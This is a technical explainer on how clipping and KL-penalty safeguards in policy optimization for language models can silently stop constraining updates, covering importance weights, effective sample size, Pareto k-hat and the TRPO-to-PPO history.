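# How to tell when trust-region safeguards in policy optimization have stopped constraining updates

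## What a trust region does and how it can stop working

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action a model might take next. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to an earlier policy that samples from the earlier one remain a reliable guide to training. Developers who fine-tune language models and image generators with reinforcement learning use two safeguards to stop the model from moving too far. Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability beyond a set range. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, grows as the model drifts from a fixed copy. Either safeguard can stay enabled for a whole training run with little or no effect, and the usual training logs may not show this.

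### Sampling, scoring and adjusting

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning repeats three steps. First, the training system samples several responses to a prompt. Next, a scoring program gives each response a number, called the reward, either by checking the answer against a known one or by running a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. Finally, an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to make tokens from high-scoring responses more probable and tokens from low-scoring responses less probable.

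Raw rewards are a noisy signal, because the same policy can earn very different rewards from one batch to the next. The standard remedy, as Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, explain, is to subtract a baseline. What remains is the advantage: how much better a sampled action or response scored than that baseline. Older methods train an extra network to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, does without one. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares them with each other:

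advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right once. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the right answer gets an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. In GRPO's basic form, every token in a response gets that response's advantage, including the sensible early steps of a solution that went wrong later.

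### Why old samples support only small changes

Generating responses takes much of the computing budget, so engineers often take several optimizer steps on one batch. After the first step, the model in training is no longer the model that wrote the responses. Importance weighting corrects for this. The importance ratio of a sampled token is

r = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the old policy)

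If the old policy chose a token 10% of the time and the current policy would choose it 20% of the time, the ratio r is 2, and the token's advantage counts double. Averaging r times the advantage over the batch gives the surrogate objective, which estimates, without new samples, how much better the current policy would do than the old one.

The estimate gets worse as the ratios move away from 1. Ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit, so a few tokens that the old policy almost never produced can dominate the gradient. The score for an early token also reflects how the old policy finished the response. Once the model would finish it differently, the score describes a continuation it no longer produces. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the exact error in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For each token, it multiplies (r − 1) by the difference between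 1 and the product of all later ratios. Both factors are near zero when the policies nearly agree, so halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter. For a large step over a long response, the product can take almost any positive value. For example, a thousand later tokens that each have a ratio of 1.01 give a product of about 21,000. The surrogate's gradient therefore predicts the true gradient only near the old policy, as *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) explains.

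Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO and its clipping rule in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training on the surrogate objective without a limit on updates scored −0.39 on average, compared with 0.82 for clipping at its best setting and 0.62 to 0.74 for penalties on KL divergence. The negative average is due to one task, a running robot called half cheetah, so it overstates how often unlimited updates fail badly, but it does show that they can leave a policy worse than it was before training.

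### Large updates toward an imperfect reward

Even a perfectly estimated gradient would point toward a higher specified reward, which rarely matches the intended quality exactly. Optimizing that reward often leads to over-optimization, where the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of a human judge and weaker proxy models as the training signal. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising.

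*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes an extreme case. Qwen3-8B, a language model, was trained with GRPO on legal questions and rewarded only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward climbed steadily, but accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072. This was almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. The answer line belonged at the end, and responses grew until the 256-token limit cut them off before they reached it. The objective included an active KL penalty toward the starting model throughout training. This was one small run with a deliberately bad reward, so it is little help in judging how strong a penalty would have prevented the collapse. But it is good evidence that including a penalty in the objective does not guarantee that the penalty will prevent one.

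*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that when a reward misjudges the best responses, performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence from the starting model and then collapse as the divergence grows. This can happen quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies over-optimized one kind of proxy reward within 200 training steps in every round, even though each round began with a corrected proxy. A limit on each update cannot prevent over-optimization alone, because many small updates can move the policy as far as a few large ones. But it can slow the policy enough for someone to evaluate the model along the way. A developer who wrongly believes the limit is working will probably check too seldom.

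### Four policies

Four distributions matter in a training run, and it is easy to take one for another.

The current policy is the model in training, with its weights as they stand at this optimizer step. The rollout policy is the distribution that actually generated the samples, as computed by the inference engine, the program that produces text quickly. The old policy is whichever policy supplies the denominator of the clipped ratio. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the KL penalty pulls toward it. (Frozen is relative: the iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each round.)

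Textbook PPO treats the old policy and the rollout policy, which collects the data, as one. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, showed that the old policy serves two separate purposes. Importance weighting needs the policy that produced the data, or the estimate is biased. Limiting the speed of change needs only a recent policy, whether or not it produced the data. To test this, they trained on 16 video games with data deliberately delayed by several iterations. When a recent policy served both purposes, training became highly unstable at even small delays. When the rollout policy served both, slightly stale data slowed learning unnecessarily. When each purpose had its own policy, performance barely suffered until the data was about eight iterations old, which in their setup means more than 500,000 steps of play.

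For language models, the old policy and the rollout policy can differ even when their weights are identical. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation notes that inference and training engines are mathematically the same in theory but give different outputs in practice because of numerical precision and hardware optimizations.

### Two measures of distance

For an old distribution p and a new distribution q over the same tokens,

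KL divergence = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

total variation = half the sum over tokens of |p − q|

KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two distributions. It is zero only when they are equal, and its value depends on which one comes first. Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, where r is the importance ratio.

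Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and an update changes their probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.2 and 0.8, the total variation is 0.1, and the KL divergence from old to new is about 0.02. A small KL divergence always means a small total variation, because the square of total variation is at most half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). But a small total variation doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If the new policy reduces a rare token's probability to almost zero, very little probability moves, yet the KL divergence can be large.

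### The clipped objective

PPO's predecessor set a hard limit on KL divergence for each update. PPO substitutes something cheaper. For each sampled token with ratio r and advantage A, the optimizer maximizes

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest edge. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the clip range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Taking the smaller of the two terms makes the estimate pessimistic. Where the clipped term is the smaller one, the token contributes a constant, which no change in the weights can affect, so its gradient is zero. Everywhere else the gradient is the same as without clipping.

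Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, work through every combination, with this result:

| Position of the ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | keeps its gradient | loses its gradient |
| From 0.8 to 1.2 | keeps its gradient | keeps its gradient |
| Above 1.2 | loses its gradient | keeps its gradient |

A token loses its gradient only when its ratio has left the range in the direction its advantage favors. If a token with positive advantage has become much less probable, or one with negative advantage much more probable, the update has gone the wrong way, and the gradient remains so that training can correct it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this asymmetry as the reason the objective is more than a two-sided cutoff. You therefore need the sign of the advantage to know whether a token outside the range still has a gradient.

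In an example with four tokens, A, B and D come from responses that scored above their group's average, and C comes from one that scored below it.

| Token | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | kept |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | lost |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | kept |
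| D | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | kept |

B and C have the same probabilities and the same ratio, but clipping affects only B. Ordinary clipping doesn't limit the gradient in cases like C, where the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. The gradient on a token's log-probability is proportional to its ratio, so such a token gets fifty times the push at a ratio of 50 that it would get at a ratio of 1. verl, an open-source training library, adds a second cutoff for this case, which by default removes the gradient from tokens with a negative advantage once their ratio passes 3.

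The clip fraction is the share of samples that a program counts as clipped, and it depends on how the program counts. Of the four tokens, three have ratios outside the range, so counting by ratio gives 75%. Only one lost its gradient, so counting by lost gradients gives 25%. verl's code uses the second, stricter count. Hugging Face's documentation describes its low and high clip metrics by which edge of the range the ratio crossed and does not mention the sign of the advantage, so clip fractions from different libraries may not be comparable without checking the code.

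A token's probability can still change after the token loses its gradient. B's own term no longer raises its probability, but A, C and D still change weights that B shares, and those changes can carry B's ratio further out. In their main theorem, Colletti and Holzinger rewrite clipping as a KL penalty with a separate strength for each token. That strength is zero except where the gradient disappears, and there the penalty exactly cancels the update the token would otherwise contribute, leaving nothing to pull the ratio back.

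GRPO keeps the clipped term and subtracts a KL penalty toward the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.04 in the original paper. This penalty pulls the policy back only toward the reference model, and the coefficient limits how strongly it pulls.

### Three ways to be inactive

An inactive safeguard is a clip or penalty that is enabled but has little or no effect on the update. It is harder to detect than a disabled safeguard, which is visible in the settings. For example, Hugging Face's trainer sets the KL coefficient to zero by default, so anyone who reads the settings can see that there is no penalty.

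A safeguard may never trigger. If the optimizer takes one step per batch and then draws new samples, the current and old policies are identical whenever it computes a gradient, so every ratio is exactly 1. At that ratio the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same value and the same gradient, as Schulman and colleagues pointed out when they proposed clipping, so clipping has no effect. One step per batch is the default in Hugging Face's trainer, whose documentation says that the clipped objective then "simplifies to the original objective". The run that introduced GRPO also appears to have worked this way, since *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update after each round of sampling.

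A safeguard may measure distance from the wrong policy. Suppose the inference engine samples with weights several steps old, or at lower precision, and the trainer then recomputes the old probabilities with its own current weights. The ratios start at 1 no matter how far the sampling policy is from the model being trained. The clip then limits movement away from the trainer's snapshot but does not account for the gap between trainer and sampler. Given Hilton and colleagues' results, this design is legitimate as long as another term corrects for where the data came from. It fails when people rely on one clip range both to limit the update and to handle that correction, which Fakoor and colleagues describe as the common approach.

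A safeguard may also measure the wrong quantity. Clipping tests only the sampled token's probability ratio, while the theory concerns the whole distribution. Qi and colleagues compare a token that falls from a probability of 0.99 to 0.80 with one that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The common token's ratio is about 0.81, which is inside the clipping range, although 0.19 of the total probability has moved to other tokens. The rare token's ratio is 100, which is far outside the range, for a shift of about 0.01. If the advantages favor both changes, clipping stops the rare token's update but allows the common token's, even though the common token's moves more probability.

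### What a quiet clip can mean

A low clip fraction can be healthy, because small updates do not need clipping. On a fresh batch from the current policy, most ratios stay near 1 and the clip is "rarely active", as Fakoor and colleagues put it. A run with a modest learning rate and frequent new samples should therefore have a low clip fraction. However, a run whose ratios equal 1 by construction will also have one, and a run that measures from the wrong snapshot or moves a lot of probability through common tokens may too.

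High readings are ambiguous too, because rounding a model's weights can shift probability ratios without any training. In *Draw Once*, Wang and Wang (2026) made 8-bit copies of a single checkpoint of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using fresh random rounding for each copy. Between two such copies, 16.3% of sampled tokens had a probability ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2. For the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family, the figure was 8.5%.

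Under the stricter count, a clip fraction of zero means that clipping changed nothing in that step. The clip fraction does not measure how far the current policy has moved from the one that produced the samples, so it cannot show whether anything needed changing.

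## 1965 to 2015: statistical checks on importance weights

Importance weights provide most of the evidence on whether a batch is still a reliable guide to the current policy. Statisticians had methods for checking these weights long before reinforcement learning was applied to language models, because surveys, physics simulations and Bayesian models all involve drawing conclusions about one distribution from samples of another.

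### Reweighting samples from another distribution

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution, the target, using samples from a second, the sampler. Each sample gets a weight:

w = (probability under the target) / (probability under the sampler)

In a training run, the target is the current policy and the sampler is the rollout policy, so w is an importance ratio measured from the rollout policy, here for a whole response. Over many samples, the average of weight times reward settles on the reward the current policy would earn, because the sampler's probability cancels:

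sum of sampler × (target / sampler) × reward = sum of target × reward

Setting every reward to 1 in this equation shows that the weights average 1. Both results require a sampler that can produce everything the target can. They also require the probabilities the inference engine used, not ones the trainer recomputed.

Suppose the rollout policy picks evenly among eight answers to a question, and only one, H, is correct. After an update, the current policy gives H a probability of 9/16 and each of the others 1/16. H then has a weight of 4.5, and each of the others has a weight of 0.5. If the reward is 1 for H and 0 for the rest, the current policy's true average reward is 9/16, or about 0.56.

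A batch that contains each answer once gives exactly the right estimate, 4.5 / 8. But 34% of random batches of eight contain no H, and their estimate is 0. Another 20% contain H twice, and their estimate is 1.13, which is higher than any possible reward. Even when each answer appears once, H carries 56% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on how often H appears.

### Effective sample size

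Effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on this loss. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for surveys in which some respondents count more than others. Take n independent measurements, each with variance σ², and average them using fixed weights. The weighted average has variance

σ² × (sum of w²) / (sum of w)²

A plain average of N measurements has variance σ² / N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

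ESS = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Equal weights give an ESS of n, and a single weight much larger than the sum of the others gives an ESS close to 1. For the batch with seven weights of 0.5 and one of 4.5, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 22. The ESS is therefore 64 / 22, or about 2.9, so the eight responses count as roughly three equally weighted ones.

In importance sampling the weights are not fixed. They depend on which samples came up, as Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out. Augustine Kong's 1992 derivation starts instead from a comparison: how many samples drawn directly from the target would give an estimate with the same variance as the weighted one? Nobody can usually compute that number, so Kong approximated it. He ignored the bias of the weighted estimate and replaced its variance with a Taylor approximation. A second approximation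 then dropped a term that depends on whether the large weights fall on samples with unusual values. What remains is

ESS ≈ n / (1 + variance of the weights)

Replacing the true variance with the batch's own variance gives Kish's formula again. Elvira and colleagues looked for a published derivation of this step and found only a blog post that one of them wrote in 2010.

Kong and his co-authors admitted in 1994 that they could not guarantee the dropped term was small. They liked the result because it did not depend on the quantity being estimated. Elvira and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because the same weighted samples can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. In training, the quantity is a gradient that also depends on the advantages, which ESS does not reflect.

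Tests on one-dimensional normal distributions compared the formula with the true ESS. When the sampler's mean was shifted away from the target's, the formula overstated the true value in every case, and by more as the gap grew. When the sampler was wider than the target, the formula sometimes understated it, giving a low ESS even though the estimate was fine. These are toy problems, so the size of the errors won't carry over to a language model. But a policy update that moves probability toward favored responses resembles the shifted mean more than the wider sampler, so it seems safer to treat the computed ESS as an overestimate.

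ESS also doesn't show whether a batch includes rare outcomes. If the target and the sampler are identical, every weight is 1 and ESS equals the batch size, so a batch of 500 has an ESS of 500. But if only one response in 10,000 earns a reward, that batch will probably contain no rewarded responses.

### Divergence and batch size

The variance of the weights has another name. Since the weights average 1, their variance is the average of (w − 1)² under the sampler, which is the definition of the chi-square divergence of the target from the sampler. The ESS fraction, ESS divided by the batch size, is therefore

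ESS fraction = 1 / (1 + chi-square divergence)

For the eight answers the divergence is 1.75 and the fraction is 1 / 2.75, or 0.36.

A link to KL divergence follows in a few steps. The average of w² under the sampler equals the average of w under the target. Write w as exp(log w). An average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of log w under the target is the KL divergence from the current policy to the rollout policy. So 1 + chi-square is at least exp(KL), and

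ESS fraction ≤ exp(−KL)

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bound differently and uses it to justify discounting old responses exponentially with age. The KL divergence in this bound is averaged over the current policy. In the eight-answer example, the divergence is 0.54, so the bound is 0.58, while the actual fraction is 0.36.

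Under the bound, a true ESS fraction of 0.9 means that the KL divergence is at most 0.105, but a low fraction does not imply a large KL divergence. Suppose an update raises one token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and barely changes the rest. The KL divergence is only 0.006, yet that token's weight of about 1,000 lowers the true ESS fraction to 0.5. Detecting this drop would take on the order of a million samples, because a typical batch won't contain the token and will show an ESS fraction close to 1. The bound applies only to the true fraction, and the KL divergence can exceed a limit calculated from a batch that missed such tokens.

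If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, the whole calculation reduces to one number. Let log w have mean m and variance s² under the sampler. The standard formulas for a log-normal variable give

average of w = exp(m + s²/2)

average of w² = exp(2m + 2s²)

The average weight must be 1, so s² = −2m, and m is zero or negative. Dividing the square of the first average by the second gives exp(−s²), and substituting for s² gives

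ESS fraction = exp(2m)

A mean log-weight of −0.05 corresponds to an ESS fraction of 0.90, and a mean of −1 corresponds to 0.14. In this case the KL divergence is −m in either direction, so the ESS fraction is the square of the bound. Small differences add up quickly over a response. If 1,000 tokens have independent log-ratios, each with a mean of −0.001, the whole response has m = −1, even though each token's ratio would typically be within about 5% of 1, far inside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2.

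Real log-weights are only roughly normal, often with heavier tails, so the formula is useful as a cross-check. The expression exp(−s²) depends only on the spread of the log-weights, while exp(2m) also requires an average weight of 1. If the two values differ by a lot, either the average weight is far from 1 or the log-weights are far from normal.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples, provided that log w stays close to its average under the target. The estimate is accurate with many more samples than that and can fail badly with far fewer. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that their theorems are more precise than this figure, because the error bounds also depend on how widely log w varies. For a rare event, the relevant target is the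 part of the distribution in which the event happens. If one response in 10,000 earns a reward and the two policies are identical, the rule gives 10,000 samples, regardless of the ESS.

One of their examples shows how misleading variance can be. The samples are counts of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target is the distribution of the same count for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL rule gives a sample size of about 3,700, though log w varies enough here to change that by a factor of about 50 either way. Using the true variance gives 2.8 million. In practice, only the estimated variance is available, and it errs in the opposite direction. In simulations with up to a million samples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even where the real error was large, because the samples that would have made the variance large had not yet appeared.

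Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that a test based on the estimated variance will declare success by some sample size that doesn't depend on the problem. The result is conceptual, because the proven bound on that sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1. The proof also doesn't cover self-normalized statistics, which include ESS. They suspected that these have the same weakness but had no proof.

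### Self-normalization and the average weight

Self-normalization divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to 1. In Bayesian statistics this is often unavoidable, because the modeller knows the target's probabilities only up to an unknown constant. It also makes estimates steadier and keeps them within the range of the observed rewards. In the batch with two H answers, the plain estimate was an impossible 1.13, but the self-normalized one is 9 / 12, or 0.75.

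Self-normalization introduces bias. Averaged over all possible batches of eight, the self-normalized estimate of H's reward is 0.43, while the true value is 0.56. The bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, so with 80 samples the estimate is only about 0.01 too low. Even with eight samples, self-normalization is worthwhile in this example because it reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.53 to 0.35.

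Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that, for large samples and bounded weights, self-normalizing is equivalent to subtracting the policy's true average reward from the rewards as a fixed baseline. The best baseline is usually a different number, so choosing it directly gives an error at least as low as self-normalizing does. They still describe self-normalization as a stable default for very small samples.

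For anyone monitoring a training run, the bigger problem with normalizing the weights is that it removes information about their overall scale. Multiplying every weight by 10 or 0.5 leaves the normalized weights unchanged. It also leaves ESS unchanged, because the constant appears squared in both the numerator and the denominator. A constant factor can be a symptom of a real fault, such as a batch that missed an important region, so the average raw weight, which should be 1, has to be checked separately. This check takes almost no computation for a language model, because its token probabilities add up to 1 and there is no unknown constant to estimate.

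The average weight matters in training as well as in monitoring. If every reward in a batch is positive, an optimizer can raise the plain estimate by making every sampled response, good or bad, more probable. This pushes the average weight above 1 without improving the policy. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims called this problem propensity overfitting in 2015, and *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019) cites it as the reason for using the self-normalized estimator.

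Self-normalizing can also create the opposite incentive. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) considers a policy trained on logged data that cover only a limited range of actions. As the policy moves toward or past the edge of that range, the average weight falls below 1. The self-normalized estimate is divided by this average, so it can rise as the policy moves away from the data. A language model gives every token some probability, which rules out the extreme case unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens. If it does, and the rollout probabilities reflect this, the average weight falls short of 1 by the probability that the current policy gives to responses the sampler could not produce.

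How far from 1 is too far? When the average is near 1, its standard error is about

√(1/ESS − 1/n)

For 512 independent samples with an ESS of 400, the standard error is 0.023, so an average weight of 0.9 is more than four standard errors low and needs an explanation. For the eight answers, the standard error is 0.47, and an average of 0.5 could easily be chance. The expected value is exactly 1 only if the current policy does not depend on the batch. After several optimizer steps on the same samples, some of the drift comes from the training itself, so the average is easiest to interpret before the first step.

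### Batches that miss the important samples

The table shows what the different statistics give for the eight-answer example. The true average reward is 0.56 throughout.

| Batch of eight | Average weight | ESS | Largest weight's share | Self-normalized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H never appears | 0.50 | 8.0 | 13% | 0 |
| H appears once | 1.00 | 2.9 | 56% | 0.56 |
| H appears twice | 1.50 | 3.4 | 38% | 0.75 |
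| H appears once, weights capped at 2 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 36% | 0.36 |

The batch with the worst estimate has the highest possible effective sample size (ESS) because all its weights are equal. The only answer with a different weight is missing from the batch. ESS measures how uneven the observed weights are, so it cannot reflect a region that no sample reached. In a batch this small, the low average weight could be due to chance. But weights average 1 over the sampler's whole distribution, so if every weight in a batch is below 1, the batch must be missing some outcome with a weight above 1.

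Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed a different statistic, the largest weight's share of the total. They suggested averaging it over repeated batches and accepting a sample size once the average falls below a threshold such as 1%. In their coin-flip example, this check correctly rejected small samples that had been accepted based on the variance. They also gave a counterexample to their own statistic, which is the eight-answer problem with N answers instead of eight. If N is one million, there is a 99.9% chance that H is missing from 1,000 samples. Every weight is then 0.5, and both the ESS of 1,000 and the largest share of 0.1% look excellent. However, the average raw weight is 0.5 instead of the expected 1, a gap that is hard to dismiss with 1,000 samples.

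Their main theorem gives this check some support. To prove that too few samples lead to failure, they used the hardest case they could find, estimating the average of the constant 1. That estimate is the average raw weight, which will very probably fall well short of 1 when the batch is much smaller than exp(KL) and log w is concentrated as the theorem requires.

But the shortfall is only as large as the probability the current policy puts on responses missing from the batch. If that probability is 0.5, the average drops to about 0.5. If it is 0.001, as with the rare token above, the average drops to about 0.999, a change too small to distinguish from noise in any realistic batch. An average near 1 is therefore good evidence that the batch represents most of the current policy's probability, but it is weak evidence about anything rare.

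### Pareto k-hat

ESS summarizes all the weights in a batch. Pareto k-hat is based on the largest ones, and it estimates how quickly still larger weights would appear if sampling continued. Aki Vehtari and Andrew Gelman introduced it in a 2015 preprint, as part of a method called Pareto smoothed importance sampling. The published version is by Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*. For S weights, the procedure is:

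1. Sort the weights and take the largest M as the tail, where M is the smaller of 0.2 × S and 3 × √S, rounded down. With 1,000 weights, M is 94. The largest weight outside the tail becomes the cutoff u.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail. In this family, the chance that a tail weight exceeds y is (1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k), where σ sets the scale and k sets how slowly the chance falls as y grows. The fitted value of k is k-hat.
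3. Replace the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, and cap them at the largest original weight. This is the smoothing, and a check that only needs k-hat can skip it.
4. Warn the user if k-hat is above the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S).

The value of k describes how quickly very large weights become rarer as their size increases. At k = 0.5, a weight twice as large is four times rarer, and at k = 1 it is only twice as rare. Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance, and the error of an estimate shrinks as usual with the square root of the sample size. From 0.5 up to 1, the variance is infinite but the average still exists. At 1 and above, the average does not exist either.

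Infinite variance at 0.5 might suggest stopping there, but nothing abrupt happens at that point. In an earlier preprint of the same paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017) found that errors grew smoothly as k increased, and that smoothed estimates remained useful up to about 0.7. The published version explains this with a rule of thumb for the number of samples a reliable smoothed estimate needs:

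S = 10^(1/(1 − k))

This requires 100 samples at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. At 0.7, halving the error takes roughly ten times as many samples instead of the usual four. Above 0.7, bias outweighs random error, so the reported error bars are unreliable at any sample size.

The 2017 preprint used a threshold of 0.7 for every sample size. Inverting the rule of thumb gives the newer threshold, which is 0.5 for 100 samples and 0.67 for 1,000, and reaches 0.7 at about 2,000. The change matters for small batches, since a k-hat of 0.6 from 100 responses is acceptable under the old threshold but not the new one. K-hat is also less informative for small batches, because the method pulls the estimate toward 0.5 as strongly as ten extra tail observations would, and a batch of 100 has only 20 real ones.

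Both thresholds apply to estimates made with smoothed weights. Raw weights need more samples at the same k, so a training run that uses raw ratios has less margin than the thresholds suggest. Unlike ESS, k-hat can account for the quantity being estimated. Vehtari and colleagues multiply the weight by that quantity, fit the positive and negative tails of the product, and use the larger k-hat.

Timonen, Siccha and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a problem much like the numerical gap between an inference engine and a trainer. In *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference*, they sampled from statistical models using a fast, approximate equation solver, then computed weights using a more accurate solver and checked k-hat. If k-hat was below 0.7, reweighting could correct the approximation. Otherwise, they had to run the sampler again with a better solver, because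 no adjustment of the weights can correct samples drawn too far from the target.

### Finite vocabularies and capped weights

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length, so it can produce only finitely many responses. If the rollout policy gives each of them nonzero probability, the importance weights are bounded. All their moments, including the variance, are then finite, and the true tail is not heavy. A k-hat of 0.8, read literally, would wrongly imply that the variance is infinite.

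Even when the weights have an upper limit, k-hat still describes how the batch behaves. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution to estimate a normal one, in 1 to 1,024 dimensions. The weights had an upper limit in every case, so the true k was always below zero. But with 1,024 dimensions the limit was about 2 × 10^77, and no sampled weight came near it. By 128 dimensions, all but a few of the 10,000 weights were practically zero. As the dimensions increased, k-hat rose past 0.7 and the errors became impractically large, just as they would with infinite variance. For language models, k-hat should therefore be interpreted for a particular number of samples, because a much larger batch might give a lower value for the same two policies.

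Like ESS, k-hat is computed only from the sampled weights. Vehtari and colleagues accept that it would fail on Chatterjee and Diaconis's example, where the observed tail would look thin but the real one would not be. They report seeing this failure in their own simulations and applications only with very small samples. Those simulations and applications mostly used smooth statistical models, where very large weights are usually accompanied by moderately large ones that make the tail detectable. A sudden jump in one rare token's probability may produce a very large weight without these moderately large ones.

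Many training systems cap large weights to reduce noise, and a logging program may compute its statistics after the cap. This can make all of these checks look better without improving the estimate. In the last row of the table, a cap of 2 raises the ESS from 2.9 to 5.3 while the estimate falls from the correct 0.56 to 0.36. Lower caps bring the ESS closer to 8. A cap also flattens the tail that k-hat depends on by making the largest weights equal.

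Capping can also make error bars unreliable. In their 2017 simulations, Vehtari and colleagues found that capped weights gave accurate error estimates when k was below 0.5 but understated the error when k was above it, where a warning would matter most. A low average weight can be a sign of capping, because capping can only lower the average. In the table, it falls from 1.00 to 0.69. But missing samples can also bring the average below 1, and telling the two causes apart requires the raw weights.

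## 2015 to 2020: clipping replaces a hard constraint and fails to bound the ratio

Checks on importance weights can show that a policy has moved too far from its samples. Trust-region methods aim to prevent this. Researchers developed these methods on simulated robots and video games, where the policy receives a state, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds, and selects an action, such as motor torques.

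### The guarantee behind TRPO

PPO's predecessor, TRPO, began with a proof. The surrogate objective misjudges a new policy because it assumes that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, showed that this error has a limit:

true performance ≥ surrogate − C × (largest KL divergence at any state)

C = 4 × (largest advantage, ignoring sign) × γ / (1 − γ)²

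Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

The surrogate's error is small for small updates because the surrogate already accounts for the first time the old and new policies choose different actions in a run. Only later disagreements cause error. If the policies disagree with probability at most α at each state, the error therefore shrinks with α², which is at most the KL divergence.

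If the advantages are exact, maximizing the right-hand side of the bound cannot lower performance. The right-hand side equals the old policy's performance when the policy is unchanged, so its maximum is at least that high. The new policy's true performance is at least as high as this maximum.

But the guarantee allows only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is 39,600 times the largest advantage. By Pinsker's inequality, an update whose largest KL divergence at any state is d can raise the surrogate by at most 100 × √(2d) times the largest advantage. The penalty therefore outweighs any possible gain unless d is below about 0.000013. The robot experiments in the TRPO paper allowed an average KL divergence of 0.01, almost 800 times as much.

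TRPO follows the form of the theory but loses its guarantee. It replaces the penalty with a hard limit on KL divergence, averaged over visited states because a separate limit at every state is impractical. For each update, it approximates the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic, finds the best direction, and proposes a step to the edge of the allowed region. A line search then measures the actual KL divergence and rejects any step that exceeds the limit or fails to improve the surrogate, trying shorter steps until one meets both conditions.

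There was little evidence at first for using the average. Schulman and colleagues could run the maximum version only on a pole-balancing task with a six-parameter policy, where it learned somewhat more slowly and had a similar effect. Two years later, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derived a bound on how far performance can fall in one update under the average limit. This bound is weaker than a guarantee of improvement, but it gives the average limit a theoretical justification beyond convenience.

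### What PPO gave up

TRPO's steps take a lot of computation, and the method doesn't work with networks that share weights between the policy and the value function, which supplies the baseline. PPO needs only ordinary gradients. In a common setup for robot tasks, it collects 2,048 time steps, splits them into 32 minibatches and makes ten passes, or epochs, through them, for a total of 320 optimizer steps per batch. Clipping is the only safeguard during those steps, because basic PPO does not measure how far the policy has moved and cannot reject a step.

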